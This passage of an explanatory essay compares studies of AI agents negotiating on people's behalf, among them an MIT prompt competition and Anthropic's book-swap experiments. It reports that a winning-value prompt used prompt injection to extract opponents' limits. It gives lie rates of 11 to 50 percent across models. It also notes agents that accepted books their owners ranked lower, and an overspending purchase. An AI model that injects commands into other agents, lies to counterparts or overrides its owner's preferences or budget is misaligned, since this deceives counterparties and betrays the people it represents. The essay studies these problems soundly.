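Instructions can include more than a budget. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition at MIT, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote bargaining strategies for their agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts. Entrants practised on sample cases and had five days to prepare their final versions. The agents then bargained over a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer.

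The results here come from an earlier version of the paper, which covers about 120,000 negotiations instead of the later total of more than 180,000.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertive, competitive behaviour).

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | higher | no significant effect |
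| Value claimed in completed deals | lower | higher |
| Value created in completed deals with several terms | no significant effect | lower |
| Value claimed across all negotiations with several terms | higher | no significant effect |

Warm agents earned more in the lease and job cases because they reached a deal more often, not because they won better terms. Suppose a deal is worth $100 to the two sides together. A warm agent that reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations and keeps $46 each time earns an average of $41.40 per negotiation. A colder agent that reaches a deal in 75 percent and keeps $52 each time averages $39.

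For the chair, where price was the only term, the paper reports that warm agents made more deals but did not claim significantly more value overall. The lower value they claimed per deal may have roughly offset the extra deals.

The entrants chose their own tone, so warm prompts may also have been better written in other ways. With so many negotiations, even effects worth very little money can be statistically significant.

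The prompt that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, relied on prompt injection, which is text that tricks another model into following it as a command. The agent used this to make opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever they then proposed anything worse, it asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

The agent ranked in the bottom 4 percent for opponents' satisfaction, and it lost the competition because the ranking counted satisfaction as well as value claimed. Someone selling a used chair to a stranger might still have preferred it to the winner. Its success at claiming value also depended on opponents falling for the trick. A newer model might have ignored it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored fake instructions in Magentic Marketplace.

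The best overall prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It told the agent to work out its goals, how much each item mattered, an acceptable price range and a walk-away point. It also told the agent to consider what the other side wanted, compare strategies and keep the analysis hidden. The agent reached a deal 81 percent of the time. Among all entrants, it ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 97th for the other side's satisfaction and the 93rd for value claimed.

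Planning thus seems to have avoided the trade-off between getting a deal and getting good terms. But this is one prompt with many parts, and nobody removed the parts one by one to see which helped.

### Why prompts matter in some experiments and not in others

The results of Anthropic's book swap seem to contradict those of the competition. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary") that half of the agents for 201 employees were told to be ruthless. The other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by about 0.12.

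The experiments varied very different things under the name of instructions.

| Experiment | What the instructions changed | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Deal | A request to bargain aggressively | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | None that was statistically significant |
| Anthropic's Project Swap | Ruthless or considerate conduct | Claude models | 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
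| Supply-chain bargaining | Stated patience | Nine models | About 31 points of the buyer's share |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | The buyer's budget | Nine models | Almost 9 points of discount |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | A complete strategy | GPT-4o mini | Clear differences in deals and value claimed |
| Zhu, Cui and colleagues | Planning steps before each message | 13 models | Large for weaker models, small for the best |

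The numbers in the last column use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the instructions. But the pattern suggests that an instruction matters more when it changes how the agent decides. An agent can compare an offer with a budget or a discount factor, but an agent told to "negotiate hard" must still work out what to ask for and when to give in, and it can comply by sounding tough while making much the same offers.

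Even instructions about conduct can change what agents do. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the book swap, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners had ranked lower, so that everyone would go home with a book. Those owners may have lost little if they liked the two books almost equally.

The effect of instructions also depends on what the model already does without them. *PieArena* added planning steps in which an agent tracked what each side seemed to want and set a goal for the next message. In the SnyderMed job case, these steps raised the joint gain from 0.754 to 0.860 for pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and from 0.800 to 0.903 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.960 to 0.970, which could be chance. On price alone, the steps narrowed the gaps between models but didn't significantly increase GPT-5's share against the students.

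GPT-4o mini, the model in the MIT competition, doesn't reason at length unless a prompt asks it to, so a prompt that made it plan added something it lacked. A newer reasoning model may do much of this planning anyway. The Claude Opus 4.5 result is a reason for caution about Project Deal, where the same model powered the stronger agents. A detailed plan might have helped those agents even though asking them to be tough did not.

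The stakes and the preparation differed too. In Project Deal, colleagues traded mostly cheap items after a short interview. The MIT entrants competed for prizes and could revise a prompt after seeing it perform badly. The entrant who wrote Inject+Voss worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation.

Whether the model matters more than the prompt therefore depends on which models and prompts researchers compare. Project Swap compared the company's cheapest model with a much stronger one, but its two instructions differed mainly in how much an agent should care about others. The result might well reverse with two models of similar strength and two prompts as different as the best and worst in the MIT competition.

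An experiment could settle this by randomly giving weak and strong models a tone, a numerical target or a full plan, then having them all bargain with the same opponents. Until then, the evidence more consistently favors paying for a stronger model. Instructions seem most worthwhile when the model is weak or when they give the agent something it can use in calculations.

### Who decides how an agent treats the other side

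If prompt injection gets the best price, an owner may want an agent that uses it, and the other side will want a rule against it. The owner, the model developer and the marketplace can each set such rules, but they have different interests.

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while still aiming for a reasonable outcome. It had considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its owner, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 adds that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models dealing with one another.

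Anthropic declined to comment, so this account rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The company's publications address the same problem but do not confirm the consultation. In April, it wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf did not yet exist. The Project Swap report compares agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

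The comparison with lawyers is imperfect because a law firm would normally refuse to represent both sides of a dispute, but Claude bargained for both sides in Project Deal and Project Swap. If a developer in this position makes every agent tougher on price, its customers as a group gain nothing, since one customer pays what another receives, and some deals will fail, so the developer has a reason to prefer agents that reach agreement. An individual owner may still want the toughest agent available. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents, and this competition could push developers towards giving owners what they want.

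Developers already seem to influence how honest agents are. In Zhu, Cui and colleagues' tests, the lie rate was about 11 percent for Grok 4, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents often lied more when they bargained over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 percent in cases with several terms and 50 percent in cases with only a price, while o4-mini's rose from 6 to 47 percent. The researchers suggest that haggling over a single price leaves agents relying on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer or an urgent deadline.

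Forbidding agents to lie might cost their owners less than they fear. The researchers call the link between lying and a larger share of the surplus strong, but by their estimate each unit of difference in lie rates is associated with only 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus. If a unit means the difference between never and always lying, an agent that lies 30 percentage points more often than its opponent gets about one percentage point more. The estimate is a correlation, and lying may pay better in some negotiations than in others.

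A marketplace can apply its rules to every agent, whoever built it. A spending cap in its payment system would have blocked the $900 iPhone purchase. A marketplace could also block messages that contain hidden commands, but checking whether a seller really has another buyer waiting would be much harder. Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study of mismatched agents, told Stanford HAI that firms should be more open about their use of AI, possibly with a push from policymakers. He also said he would not let an AI negotiate his next car purchase.

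Agents that are honest and stay within their budgets can still differ greatly in bargaining skill. Michelle Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that strong models could help people who had never been able to afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if the best agents went mainly to the richest people. A marketplace could give both sides the same model, as the MIT competition did, but owners who could write or buy a better prompt would still have an advantage.
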